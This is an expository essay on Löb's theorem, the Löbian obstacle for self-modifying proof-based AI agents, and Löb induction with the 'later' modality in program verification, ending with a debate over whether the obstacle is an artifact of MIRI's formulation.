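# Löb's rule in program verification and the Löbian obstacle: why the "later" modality does not give an agent trust in its own proofs

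## Löb's theorem and the agent that must trust its successor

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. A theory proves the statement "if this theory has a proof of φ, then φ" only for those φ that it also proves outright. One would want a theory to prove the statement for every φ, since it seems to express only modest confidence in the theory's proofs.

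Program verifiers, who prove mathematically that software meets its specification, use a "Löb rule" that lets them prove a claim about a program by assuming that the claim holds one computation step later. For researchers on self-modifying AI, Löb's theorem creates a barrier they call the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that a successor with the same theory will prove only truths. The verifiers' rule seems circular but is sound, which raises the question of whether the obstacle arises only from how the AI researchers set up their problem.

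### Proofs and their numbers

A formal theory T consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Peano Arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. T ⊢ φ, read "T proves φ", means that some proof in T ends with φ. A computer can check whether a given list is a proof without interpreting the sentences.

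Peano Arithmetic, though, is about numbers rather than proofs. Kurt Gödel connected the two by using numbers as codes for sentences and proofs, which are finite strings of symbols. A theory of arithmetic can then be used to reason about proofs indirectly, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain. For example, let the symbol 0 have the number 1 and the symbol = the number 2, and use these numbers as exponents of successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. Many other codings would work. The essential requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, is that the coding be a purely mechanical routine.

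Once sentences and proofs are coded as numbers, "p is the code of a correct proof in T of the sentence with code x" becomes a statement about two numbers, Proof(p, x), which we can check by calculation. The sentence □φ is short for "there is a number p such that Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝)", where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made from outside T, while □φ is an arithmetical sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove.

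Much of what follows turns on the difference between checking a proof and trusting proofs in advance. Take one particular number p and one sentence φ. T always proves

Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

If p codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ and therefore proves the implication "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does not code such a proof, T can show this by calculation, and the implication is provable because its antecedent is refutable. Given a specific proof, T can therefore derive its conclusion with no extra assumption.

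The sentence □φ → φ is much stronger, because it covers every possible proof of φ. Logicians call it a reflection principle, and the collection of all such sentences, one for each φ, is the soundness schema. Every instance is true if T proves only truths, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* assumes that Peano Arithmetic does. T also proves the cases p = 0, p = 1, p = 2 and so on, one at a time. It cannot in general combine these infinitely many cases into one finite proof, and Löb's theorem gives the exact condition under which it can.

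### The theorem and its proof

The proof needs three facts about □, now called the derivability conditions. Löb stated them in the same paper, as a simpler replacement for the conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939.

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that its code passes the test.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ, add one line, and the result is a proof of ψ.
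- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the reasoning behind D1 itself.

D1 is a rule that applies to sentences T has already proved. It does not justify the implication φ → □φ, which means that φ is provable if it is true. This implication fails for many sentences.

The last ingredient is self-reference. Gödel's diagonalization lemma provides, for any property C(x) that T's language can express, a sentence B such that T ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). Applying the lemma to the property "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ" gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ.

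Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The claim is that T ⊢ φ. Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a section of a free textbook, sets out the derivation in numbered steps. In the notation used here, T proves each of the following:

1. □φ → φ (the supposition)
2. L ↔ (□L → φ) (diagonalization lemma)
3. □(L → (□L → φ)) (D1, from the left-to-right half of 2)
4. □L → □(□L → φ) (D2, from 3)
5. □L → (□□L → □φ) (D2 again, from 4)
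6. □L → □□L (D3)
7. □L → □φ (from 5 and 6)
8. □L → φ (from 7 and 1)
9. L (from 8 and the right-to-left half of 2)
10. □L (D1, from 9)
11. φ (from 8 and 10)

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, even an absurd one. The derivation uses the supposition only at line 8, to replace "φ is provable" with φ. The remaining steps are routine.

The textbook also gives the informal argument behind this, a proof that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since X is true, Santa Claus exists. Assuming X therefore leads to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists, which proves the conditional "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". That conditional is X itself, so X is true and Santa Claus exists. This is a paradox, but replacing "true" with "provable" turns it into an ordinary theorem, because the step from φ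 being provable to φ itself then requires □φ → φ, which the theory T cannot prove for most φ.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that T does not prove it. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. The answer is not obvious, but it follows directly from Löb's theorem. The equivalence gives T ⊢ □H → H, so T proves H.

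Löb's theorem also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let φ be ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of a contradiction", which is the arithmetical statement of T's consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this sentence, then T proves ⊥. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency. This limit is relative to T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses about formal provability in general. A stronger theory may prove T consistent, but if the stronger theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency either. The result is not specific to Peano Arithmetic, since the Open Logic Project states Löb's theorem for every theory that has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms, contains a small fragment of arithmetic, and satisfies D1 to D3.

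A corollary that will matter for agents is that a consistent T cannot prove of any sentence ψ that ψ is unprovable in T. Everything follows from a contradiction, so T ⊢ □⊥ → □ψ. If T proved ¬□ψ, it would therefore also prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In June 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety, released a draft paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, creating a repeating pattern. The logic is the same whether the successor is a separate machine or the agent's own next version.

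The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a goal G and a theory T. It performs an action only after finding a proof in T that performing it implies G. If it finds no proof, it falls back on a default, such as doing nothing.

A small example shows where this goes wrong. Agent A looks after a water tank, and its goal G is that the tank never overflows. A is slow, so it considers installing a faster agent B to control the inlet valve from tomorrow on. B follows the same rule as A and uses the same theory T. Let bₖ be the sentence "B opens the valve to setting k". B opens the valve to setting k only after finding a proof in T of bₖ → G. If B finds no proof for any setting, the valve stays shut, and T proves that a shut valve cannot make the tank overflow.

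By its own rule, A may install B only after proving in T that if it installs B, then G. It does not know which setting B will choose. (If A could work out B's choices beforehand, it would hardly need B.) So A has to argue in general terms, from the way B makes decisions:

1. bₖ → □(bₖ → G). If B opens the valve to k, then a proof exists that doing so keeps the tank from overflowing. A gets this by reading B's code.
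2. □(bₖ → G) → (bₖ → G). If a proof exists that the setting is safe, then the setting is safe.
3. bₖ → G. Assume bₖ. Line 1 gives the existence of the proof, line 2 turns that into bₖ → G, and with bₖ this yields G.

If A did this for every k and also dealt with the shut valve, it could install B. Line 2 takes A from "my successor proved the action good" to "the action is good". It is an instance of the soundness schema, with bₖ → G in place of φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T already proves bₖ → G, which is line 3. A can therefore approve B for exactly those settings that T proves safe without any mention of what B has proved. A had wanted to leave the work of finding those proofs to B.

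A needs the schema □φ → φ only where φ has the form bₖ → G, but restricting the schema to these sentences does not help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. If T proved line 2 for every setting, it would also prove bₖ → G for every setting, including the one that opens the valve fully and floods the tank. B could find that proof and would be free to act on it. The same holds for any stronger theory that proves line 2 for its own proofs, so strengthening T in this way cannot safely supply the missing trust.

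A cannot avoid line 2 by proving that B will never find a proof for a dangerous setting. This would require a proof in T that T does not prove some sentence bₖ → G, and by the corollary above, no consistent T contains such a proof.

A could instead wait until B produces a specific proof, then check it. This works without a soundness assumption, because T proves Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ for each particular p. But A must keep running and check every proof before B touches the valve, which makes B an assistant whose work A reviews. If A rewrites itself into B, A is no longer there to review the proofs.

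Capping the length of B's proofs changes the logic, though it is less clear that it improves A's position. If B considers only proofs of at most a million symbols, there are finitely many candidates, and T can prove that the existence of such a proof of φ implies φ by repeating the argument for a single p for each candidate. But that argument runs through every proof B could ever find, which is at least as much work as B's own search. Löb's theorem can also still apply to an agent with limited resources, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved an effective version of it for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

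A could reason in a theory that is stronger than B's and has T's soundness schema among its axioms. Each successor would then need a weaker theory than its predecessor's.

The same theorem helps in a related problem. A paper by Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, which MIRI announced on the same day as the tiling paper, applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If φ is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate, so φ is true. This argument can be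 formalized in T, so T ⊢ □φ → φ. Löb's theorem then gives T ⊢ φ, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

Here T proves □φ → φ without assuming its own soundness, because the programs' code makes φ true when φ has a proof. But a proof that a tank setting is safe does not make it safe, so A needs a reason to believe what T proves about the tank, and T cannot provide one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the formalism as a way to expose a difficulty. They did not claim that Löb's theorem will block AI, or that a capable system would have to decide by searching for proofs in arithmetic. A later expository note by LaVictoire, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, explains the institute's interest in similar terms. The theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world, and it comes up when researchers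 use formal verification or want to "cleanly prove things in model problems". The water tank is one such model problem, and it leaves out the probabilities, costs and evidence short of proof that a real controller would have.

In the 2013 abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report technical methods that avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. They extend the formalism to partially known deterministic environments, and they call their extension to probability and expected utility "very crude". They leave open what fundamental rule a self-modifying agent should use under uncertainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still cite Löb's theorem as the source of serious obstacles for tiling agents that must prove their actions good, and they work instead with agents that maximise expected utility.

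## How "later" works and why verifiers use Löb's rule

Suppose a verifier wants to prove that a function that calls itself never crashes. She has checked that every instruction other than the recursive call is harmless. That call is safe if the function never crashes, which is the claim she is trying to prove. Loops raise the same difficulty, since the last instruction of a loop jumps back to the first.

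Sometimes each call works on a smaller input than the one before, and ordinary induction on the size of the input settles the matter. But a web server should run until someone switches it off, and nothing about it need shrink from one request to the next. For such programs the verifier would like to assume the claim while she proves it. Written as a rule of logic, this is

(P → P) → P,

or "if P follows from P, then P". The rule is worthless, because P → P holds for every P, including false ones, so the rule proves everything.

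Proof assistants, programs in which people write proofs for a computer to check, face the same problem. Many of them treat a proposition as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces data of that type. Ordinary programming languages provide recursion through an operator like fix, which takes a function f and returns a solution of x = f(x). Applying fix to the function that returns its input unchanged would give a one-line "proof" of any proposition, including 0 = 1, as Gratzer (2025) illustrates in *A modal deconstruction of Löb induction*. The proof assistants Coq and Agda avoid this by accepting only structural recursion, in which each call works on a part of the original input. That is enough for ordinary inductive arguments, as Gratzer notes, but not for many of the equations researchers use to describe programming languages.

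Some circular definitions are harmless, though. Compare two attempts to define an infinite list of numbers, or stream:

- s = s
- zeros = 0 : zeros

The colon puts a number in front of a stream. Every stream satisfies the first equation, so that equation doesn't define a particular stream. The right-hand side of the equation for zeros, an example from Clouston and Goré's *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015), gives a 0 before it refers back to zeros, so the equation has exactly one solution, and a computer can produce as many of its elements as needed.

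The modality ▷, pronounced "later", lets a logic enforce this order. ▷P means that P holds with one step fewer remaining, and Löb induction is the rule

(▷P → P) → P.

When proving P, the verifier may assume only ▷P, which is weaker than P. The one-line proof that returns its input unchanged no longer works, because it proves P → P, and the rule requires ▷P → P.

### Truth at a number of steps

To make "one step fewer" precise, suppose we watch a program for a limited number of steps and ignore what happens afterwards. "The program does not crash" then becomes a series of claims that it does not crash within 0 steps, within 1 step, within 2 steps, and so on. In *Logical Step-Indexed Logical Relations*, Dreyer, Ahmed and Birkedal (2011) let a proposition stand for the set of step counts at which it holds. The set has to be closed downwards, so a proposition that holds at 5 also holds at every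 smaller count. This suits safety claims, since a program that does not crash within five steps also does not crash within three. A proposition can therefore hold at no count, at every count up to some number, or at all counts. The verifier wants to show that her claim holds at all counts.

"P and Q" holds at n when both P and Q hold at n. P → Q holds at n when, for every k ≤ n, if P holds at k then Q holds at k. The definition covers every k ≤ n because checking only n might give a result that is not closed downwards. For example, if P holds only at 0 and Q holds nowhere, then "if P then Q" would be false at 0 but true at every n > 0.

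Two clauses define "later":

- ▷P holds at 0, whatever P is.
- ▷P holds at n + 1 exactly when P holds at n.

Other authors number the steps differently. *First Steps in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory* (Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues, 2012) starts at 1, and Dreyer and colleagues add a count 0 at which even contradictions hold. Both choices only shift the numbers by one.

The effect of ▷ is easiest to see on a contradiction, ⊥, which holds at no step count.

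| | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| ▷⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ▷▷⊥ | true | true | false | false |

Each added ▷ makes the proposition true at one more count, but no fixed number makes it true at all counts, so the logic never proves ▷⊥, ▷▷⊥ or any longer version. The first column also shows that ▷P → P is not a law, since ▷⊥ holds at 0 and ⊥ does not.

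The converse, P → ▷P, holds for every P. Suppose P holds at some count. If the count is 0, ▷P holds automatically. If it is n + 1, P also holds at n, because propositions are closed downwards, and so ▷P holds at n + 1.

Löb induction needs only slightly more work. Suppose that ▷P → P holds at n. By the definition of implication, P holds at every k ≤ n at which ▷P holds. We can now go up from 0:

1. ▷P holds at 0 automatically, so P holds at 0.
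2. If P holds at k, and k + 1 ≤ n, then ▷P holds at k + 1, so P holds at k + 1.
3. By ordinary induction, P holds at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n.

Since n was arbitrary, (▷P → P) → P holds at every step count. Ordinary induction requires a proof at 0 and a separate proof that if the property holds at one number, it holds at the next. Löb induction combines the two, because the first clause for ▷ makes ▷P true at 0. At each later count, the assumption ▷P says only that P holds at the count below, which the argument has already established.

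Clouston and Goré put the same idea in terms of counterexamples. If P fails anywhere, there is a smallest count at which it fails, which they call the "last refuter" because counts go down as time passes. At that count ▷P holds and P does not, so ▷P → P is false there. A proof of ▷P → P therefore rules out a smallest counterexample, which means that P has no counterexamples.

The guard also blocks the Santa Claus paradox. Let S be "Santa Claus exists", and let X be a sentence equivalent to ▷X → S, instead of X → S as in the original paradox. Such an X exists because its truth at any count depends only on its truth at lower counts. Assuming X gives ▷X → S, and the law P → ▷P gives ▷X, so S follows. This proves X → S. In the original, X → S is equivalent to X, so X holds and S follows. Here, proving X requires ▷X → S, but X → S yields only ▷X → ▷S. The argument stops there unless ▷S → S is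 available, in which case Löb induction proves S directly.

### A loop that never crashes

Take a machine with a memory and two registers, A and B, that runs this program:

- Instruction 0: load into B the number stored at the address in A.
- Instruction 1: add 1 to B.
- Instruction 2: jump to instruction 0.

The addition and the jump always succeed. The load succeeds if A holds the address of an allocated memory cell; otherwise the machine gets stuck, which counts as a crash. The program never finishes, so the verifier cannot follow it to the end.

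She needs a definition of safety, and Appel, Melliès and colleagues (2007), in *A Very Modal Model of a Modern, Major, General Type System*, supply one that fits any machine that runs in steps. Every state is safe for 0 steps. A state is safe for k + 1 steps if the machine can take a step from it and every state it can step to is safe for k steps. Let safe(s) be the proposition that holds at n when state s is safe for n steps. The definition yields a "step rule":

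If s can take a step, and ▷safe(s′) holds for every next state s′, then safe(s).

At count 0 there is nothing to prove. At count n + 1, ▷safe(s′) means that s′ is safe for n steps, so s is safe for n + 1 steps.

Let P be the specification "every state in which the machine is at instruction 0, 1 or 2 of this program, and A holds the address of an allocated cell, is safe". The proof goes as follows:

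1. Assume ▷P.
2. Let s be any state that meets the conditions in P.
3. The machine can take a step from s. If it is at instruction 0, the load succeeds because A holds a good address. The other two instructions always succeed.
4. The next state s′ also meets the conditions. The machine is again at one of the three instructions, and none of them changes A or frees memory.
5. ▷P therefore gives ▷safe(s′).
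6. The step rule gives safe(s). Since s was any state that meets the conditions, this proves P.
7. Lines 1 to 6 prove ▷P → P, so Löb induction gives P, with no assumption left.

When s is at instruction 2, line 5 uses the claim about instruction 0 to justify a jump back to instruction 0, which looks circular. The assumption gives safety for one step fewer than the verifier has to show, but that is enough because the jump itself takes a step. In a run of two steps from instruction 2, the jump leads to instruction 0 with one step left, and the load then leads to instruction 1 with none left. A state with no steps left is safe by definition.

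The assumption also covers s, so the verifier could try to skip lines 3 and 4 and apply it to s. That would give her ▷safe(s), but she has to prove safe(s), and only a step of the machine lets her remove the ▷.

Now suppose that a programmer mistypes instruction 1, so that it adds 1 to A. The loop then moves through memory until it passes the last allocated address. Line 4 fails, since A may no longer hold a good address after the addition. No other proof would work, because P is false from count 3 on. If the machine starts at instruction 1 with the last allocated address in A, it adds, jumps, and crashes on the load. Every state that meets the conditions is still safe at count 2, so ▷P holds at count 3. Since P is false there, ▷P → P is also false, and this is the premise that Löb induction needs.

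Appel and colleagues treat realistic machine code in the same way. They give each address in a program a type specifying what the registers must contain for a jump to that address to be safe. They assume all of these types "later", check the instructions one at a time, and apply the Löb rule once to the whole program. Their version of the rule also allows a side assumption, such as that the program's code is in memory, provided that the assumption stays true as the machine runs. They have to check this condition because their propositions may describe memory, which changes, and need not be closed downwards, so P → ▷P can fail in their model. It always holds for Dreyer and colleagues, whose propositions are all closed downwards.

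The result covers programs that run forever, even though each step count is finite. Any crash happens after finitely many steps, so a program that is safe for every n never crashes. An adequacy theorem is needed to get from a proof of P in the logic to the conclusion that the real program never crashes. Appel and colleagues proved one for their machine and checked it in Coq.

### Definitions that refer to themselves

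The same guard works for data. Birkedal and colleagues describe a type by a sequence of sets, where the set at n contains what one can learn about an element in n steps. For streams of numbers, the set at 1 contains single numbers, the set at 2 contains pairs, the set at 3 contains triples, and so on. When a step passes, one moves from n + 1 to n and loses the last number. The "later" for types, written ▶, shifts the sequence by one place and puts a set with a single dummy element at the start.

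A recursive definition of an element of X is then a function from ▶X to X. It takes the element being defined, as it will be available later, and returns the element itself. Birkedal and colleagues prove that every such function has exactly one fixed point. We construct the fixed point by applying the function to the dummy element to get the approximation at 1, applying it to that approximation to get the one at 2, and so on. For the function that puts a 0 in front of a stream, this produces (0), then (0, 0), then (0, 0, 0), which are the finite beginnings of zeros.

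Some useful programs do not pass the test. Gratzer and Birkedal (2022), in *A stratified approach to Löb induction*, give the example of filter, which keeps only the elements of a stream that have some property. If it looks for even numbers in a stream of odd numbers, it searches forever for a first element. The guard therefore rejects filter, even for uses that would work.

Appel and colleagues needed the guard for a less obvious circularity in the meaning of types for memory. A program can store functions in memory cells, and those functions can read and write the same cells, so whether a value has a given type depends on what the cells contain. Suppose a "world" lists the type of every cell, and a type is a set of pairs of a world and a value. Each definition depends on the other, and no sets satisfy both. There would be at least as many worlds as types, since a cell can have any type.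 But there would also be more types than worlds, since any set of these pairs is a type, and a set always has more subsets than members.

Their solution gives each world a number of remaining steps. In a world with n steps left, the type of a memory cell describes only worlds with fewer than n steps left, so one can construct the worlds in order of steps left, starting from zero. This restriction makes no difference to a running program, because reading a cell takes a step, which leaves fewer than n steps by the time the program has the value.

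### From Nakano's modality to current proof assistants

Nakano's *A Modality for Recursion* (2000) proposed the "later" modality, written ▷, to handle self-referential formulas, including ones that produce Russell's paradox in an ordinary logic. Nakano took the idea from provability logic and used it to give the fixed-point combinator, a piece of code that produces recursion, the type (▷X → X) → X. This type is Löb induction read as a statement about programs.

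Andrew Appel and David McAllester introduced step counts in 2001 for proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof of its own safety for the recipient's computer to check. The 2007 paper by Appel and colleagues combined step counts with Nakano's modality. Nakano had used the modality to keep programs from running forever, but Appel and colleagues applied it to machine code that may well run forever, and extended it to memory.

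Dreyer and colleagues call proofs with explicit step counts tedious and error-prone, and report that arithmetic about steps had obscured the substance of an earlier proof by two of them. They designed a logic in which ▷ replaces explicit step counts, and used it to prove that pairs of programs behave alike in every context. Birkedal and colleagues then extended "later" from propositions to types in the topos of trees, a single mathematical setting that generalises several of the earlier models. Clouston and Goré showed that a computer can always decide whether a formula is valid in the propositional part of the topos's logic (the part without "for all" and "there exists"). By 2015 they could list applications of "later" to Java, graphical user interfaces and programs that react to a stream of events.

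The best-known descendant is Iris, a logic for programs that change memory. Aagaard, Sterling and Birkedal (2023), in *A Denotationally-based Program Logic for Higher-order Store*, name it among the state-of-the-art program logics and adapt its methods in their own logic, Tulip. Tulip has Löb induction as a basic rule, and its other rules show where a verifier can use the assumption. For example, to prove that something holds after the program reads a memory cell, it is enough to prove that it holds later. Aagaard and colleagues describe such execution steps as "fuel" for removing the ▷ from the induction hypothesis, which the step rule did in the loop example.

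Building ▷ into a proof assistant's own language has been harder. The natural way to run a recursive definition is to unfold it whenever necessary, replacing each self-reference with the definition. Gratzer and Birkedal proved that, under mild conditions, a type checker that does this cannot always finish. Any function f on the natural numbers can be written as the stream f(0), f(1), f(2), .... With unfolding, the checker has to treat two such streams as equal exactly when the two functions agree on every input, and no algorithm can decide that. This result does not affect the soundness of Löb induction. The problem also does not arise when one defines the step-count model inside an existing proof assistant, as Appel and colleagues did in Coq, because Löb induction is then an ordinary theorem about the model.

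In 2025, Gratzer tried to get around the result by deriving Löb induction from something simpler, the proposition "for some n, a contradiction holds n steps later". He calls this a doomsday proposition. In the table above, it corresponds to every column eventually turning true if one keeps adding rows. To derive Löb induction from it, suppose that ▷P → P and that a contradiction holds, say, three steps later. A contradiction implies anything, so ▷▷▷P holds. Applying ▷P → P behind two ▷s, then behind one, then behind none removes all three and leaves P.

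Adding the doomsday proposition as an axiom would bring back the type-checking problem. Gratzer therefore works with types for which assuming the proposition makes no difference, such as the booleans and the natural numbers. He conjectures but has not proved that the resulting system, Gatsby, has decidable type checking and computes actual numbers from recursive definitions.

*Logical Relations on Display* (Schaefer, He and New, 2026) presents a library of about 35,000 lines for Cubical Agda, a version of Agda, that uses both ways of working. The library contains a machine-checked step-indexed proof of canonicity, the property that, for example, a complete program of boolean type always amounts to true or false. The main version needs no special support from the proof assistant, and an alternative version uses an extension of Cubical Agda with guarded recursion built in.

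## Three views of what the verifiers' success shows

A verifier who assumes that her claim holds one step later gets correct results, but a theory that assumes all of its own proofs are correct proves everything, including contradictions. Some people conclude from the verifiers' success that the Löbian obstacle is an artifact of how MIRI set up its problem. Others reply that the two rules named after Löb have the same form but concern different things, so the success of one is no evidence about the other. One can also accept that the obstacle is real and still think that counting steps removes part of it.

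### The obstacle as an artifact

The closest thing to a published argument that the obstacle is an artifact is a series of comments by Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student who had worked on verification. He was replying to *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong by Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, which argued that theoretical advances often come decades after the necessary tools exist. One of its examples was a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, which MIRI hoped would help with Löb's theorem. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold the result because it had not thought concretely enough about the problem.

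His first reason was that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different. His second was that program analysts, who write software that checks other software, routinely prove facts about programs. They do this even though Rice's theorem, which generalises Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, rules out any algorithm that decides for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. Analysts avoid this limit by letting their tools report "unsure" when they can't establish whether a program meets its specification. For example, a tool may look for a condition that guarantees halting, and report "unsure" about programs that halt for some other reason.

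Steinhardt sketched how a self-modifying program could use this. Suppose the program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the world and computes a score. When it considers a new procedure for choosing actions, it looks for a proof that, from some point on, its scores will always be higher than under the old procedure. For arbitrary procedures this is probably undecidable, but the program can pick one that is easy to analyse. It could sort the states of the world into finitely many groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. An algorithm can check claims about the resulting finite diagram. If the analysis is inconclusive, the program tries another procedure.

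One commenter asked whether an optimiser could use program analysis to predict that its future decisions would serve its goals, without simulating every one. Steinhardt answered that an analyser accepts any code as input, and that nothing special happens when it analyses its own.

Those who replied disputed the step from undecidability to Löb's theorem. Benja Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops, wrote that work on the Löbian obstacle had nothing to do with getting around undecidability. Anyone familiar with Rice's theorem knows that it still allows many useful classes of programs to be analyzed. Steinhardt had also suggested that an AI accept a modification only if it comes with a proof of safety, and Fallenstein replied that MIRI's problem starts there. Steinhardt considers such an AI safe because he believes that a modification with a safety proof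 is in fact safe. The AI needs the same belief about its successor's proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that belief correct.

Fallenstein then imagined a line of a million AIs, each building the next. The people who build the first cannot examine the design of the last, which rests on principles they do not understand. They need a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors. The first AI needs that argument too, because it is not much smarter than they are.

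The commenter who had asked about optimisers said that analysers never run into Löb's theorem because they do not assert their own soundness, and because they search only for proofs of a shape that a human has designed. The commenter had written a checker for Microsoft's .NET platform that tracks which types of data can be on the stack after each instruction. The checker could fill in the types mechanically, but a person had to think of tracking them. An AI that could use only ready-made proof strategies would have large gaps in its abilities.

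Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling research at a MIRI workshop, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated his result. But he thought Steinhardt had missed the point, which was that no one had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". For programs that search for proofs, he added, simple Gödelian arguments show that we cannot prove the claims we want.

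Steinhardt accepted that an AI cannot approve a modification merely by arguing that its modified self will do only what it proves safe. He concluded that the AI should instead examine the modification in detail, and that there was no need to develop a new subfield of logic to rescue that simple argument. He also wanted concrete examples of such a need, since everything he had seen in AI and verification suggested there was none. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no real-world example of a self-rewriting general AI, because nobody could yet write down any general AI.

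Steinhardt argued from program analysis in general, which need not involve Löb induction. The shared rule provides a stronger argument. No published defence of it in exactly this form has turned up, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. Löb's theorem and Löb induction are two instances of one principle.
2. Verifiers apply the principle to real programs every day, and it does not lead them to false conclusions.
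3. The principle is therefore not what causes the trouble for agents.
4. The trouble must come from something that MIRI's problem adds, namely the encoding of trust as an arithmetical sentence about the code numbers of proofs.

The literature gives the first premise good support. Ramesh (2023), in *Introspective Theories and Geminal Categories*, describes the "same formal pattern" in provability logic and in guarded recursion, the kind of recursion that "later" permits. His dissertation covers both with a single class of mathematical structures, which contain an internal version of themselves. Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, reorganises part of this theory around an abstract notion of coding. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) adds that the modal form of Löb's theorem,

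□(□φ → φ) → □φ,

corresponds to induction, which is also what Löb induction amounts to.

The two logics may even be the same in one important case. Appel and colleagues, who gave "later" its name and its symbol, believed they were using Nakano's modality. A post on the blog *The Updated Scholar*, *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”*, points out that the formula (▷P → P) → P does not hold in their system. It has only the weaker rule that if ▷P → P is a theorem, so is P. The blogger believes, but has not proved, that this system is ordinary provability logic. If so, a logic that Appel and colleagues used to verify machine code has the same laws as the logic of □.

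The provability form also has a constructive use in programming. Stephen Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem lets a programmer define a program that uses its own source code. According to *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017), the theorem's type is the modal form of Löb's theorem given above, with □A read as "code for a program of type A".

Someone who blames the encoding could then rewrite the water-tank problem with "later". Let P be the claim that an agent of a certain design, once in charge of the valve, never lets the tank overflow. At each step, the agent either sets the valve or hands control to a successor of the same design. To prove P, they would assume ▷P.

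- If the agent hands over control, this takes a step, and ▷P covers the successor for the steps that remain.
- If the agent sets the valve, the prover must show that the tank does not overflow during this step. ▷P covers the agent afterwards.

Together the two cases give ▷P → P, and Löb induction gives P. The argument does not assume that everything the agent proves is true, but it does need each valve setting to be safe for one step. Its defender would treat that as an ordinary fact about the agent's code, to be checked the way a verifier checks a single instruction.

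The closest published work to this emphasis on encoding is a LessWrong post, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*. It proposes that any claim of soundness must specify how the logic's sentences map to what they are about, and notes that the proof of Löb's theorem relies on one such mapping, the Gödel numbering.

### Same form, different subject

Two operations can obey the same law and still differ in other ways. Addition and set union both give the same result in either order, but 3 plus 3 is 6, while the union of a set with itself is the same set. Someone who thinks the two Löb rules have separate subjects can therefore accept everything Ramesh proved about their common pattern and still dispute what follows from it.

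The page on Löb's theorem in the nLab, a wiki for category theory and related mathematics, presents the provability version first and Löb induction as a variant. It describes the assumptions about "later" as "usually quite different" from those about provability, and gives the law P → ▷P as an example. The counterpart for provability, φ → □φ, does not hold in general.

In the page's discussion, the contributor who added the variant in August 2022 complained that the two principles have the same name, but conceded that the usage is very well established. The contributor would probably call the provability version "Gödel-Löb" and the guarded version "Nakano-Löb". Separate names would make it harder to argue that because verifiers use "Löb's rule" safely, agents could too.

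□φ is a claim about proofs, whereas a verifier who assumes ▷P for her loop is making an assumption about registers and memory cells, whose meaning does not depend on proofs. Gratzer and Birkedal trace Löb induction back to provability but describe the intuition behind "later" as temporal.

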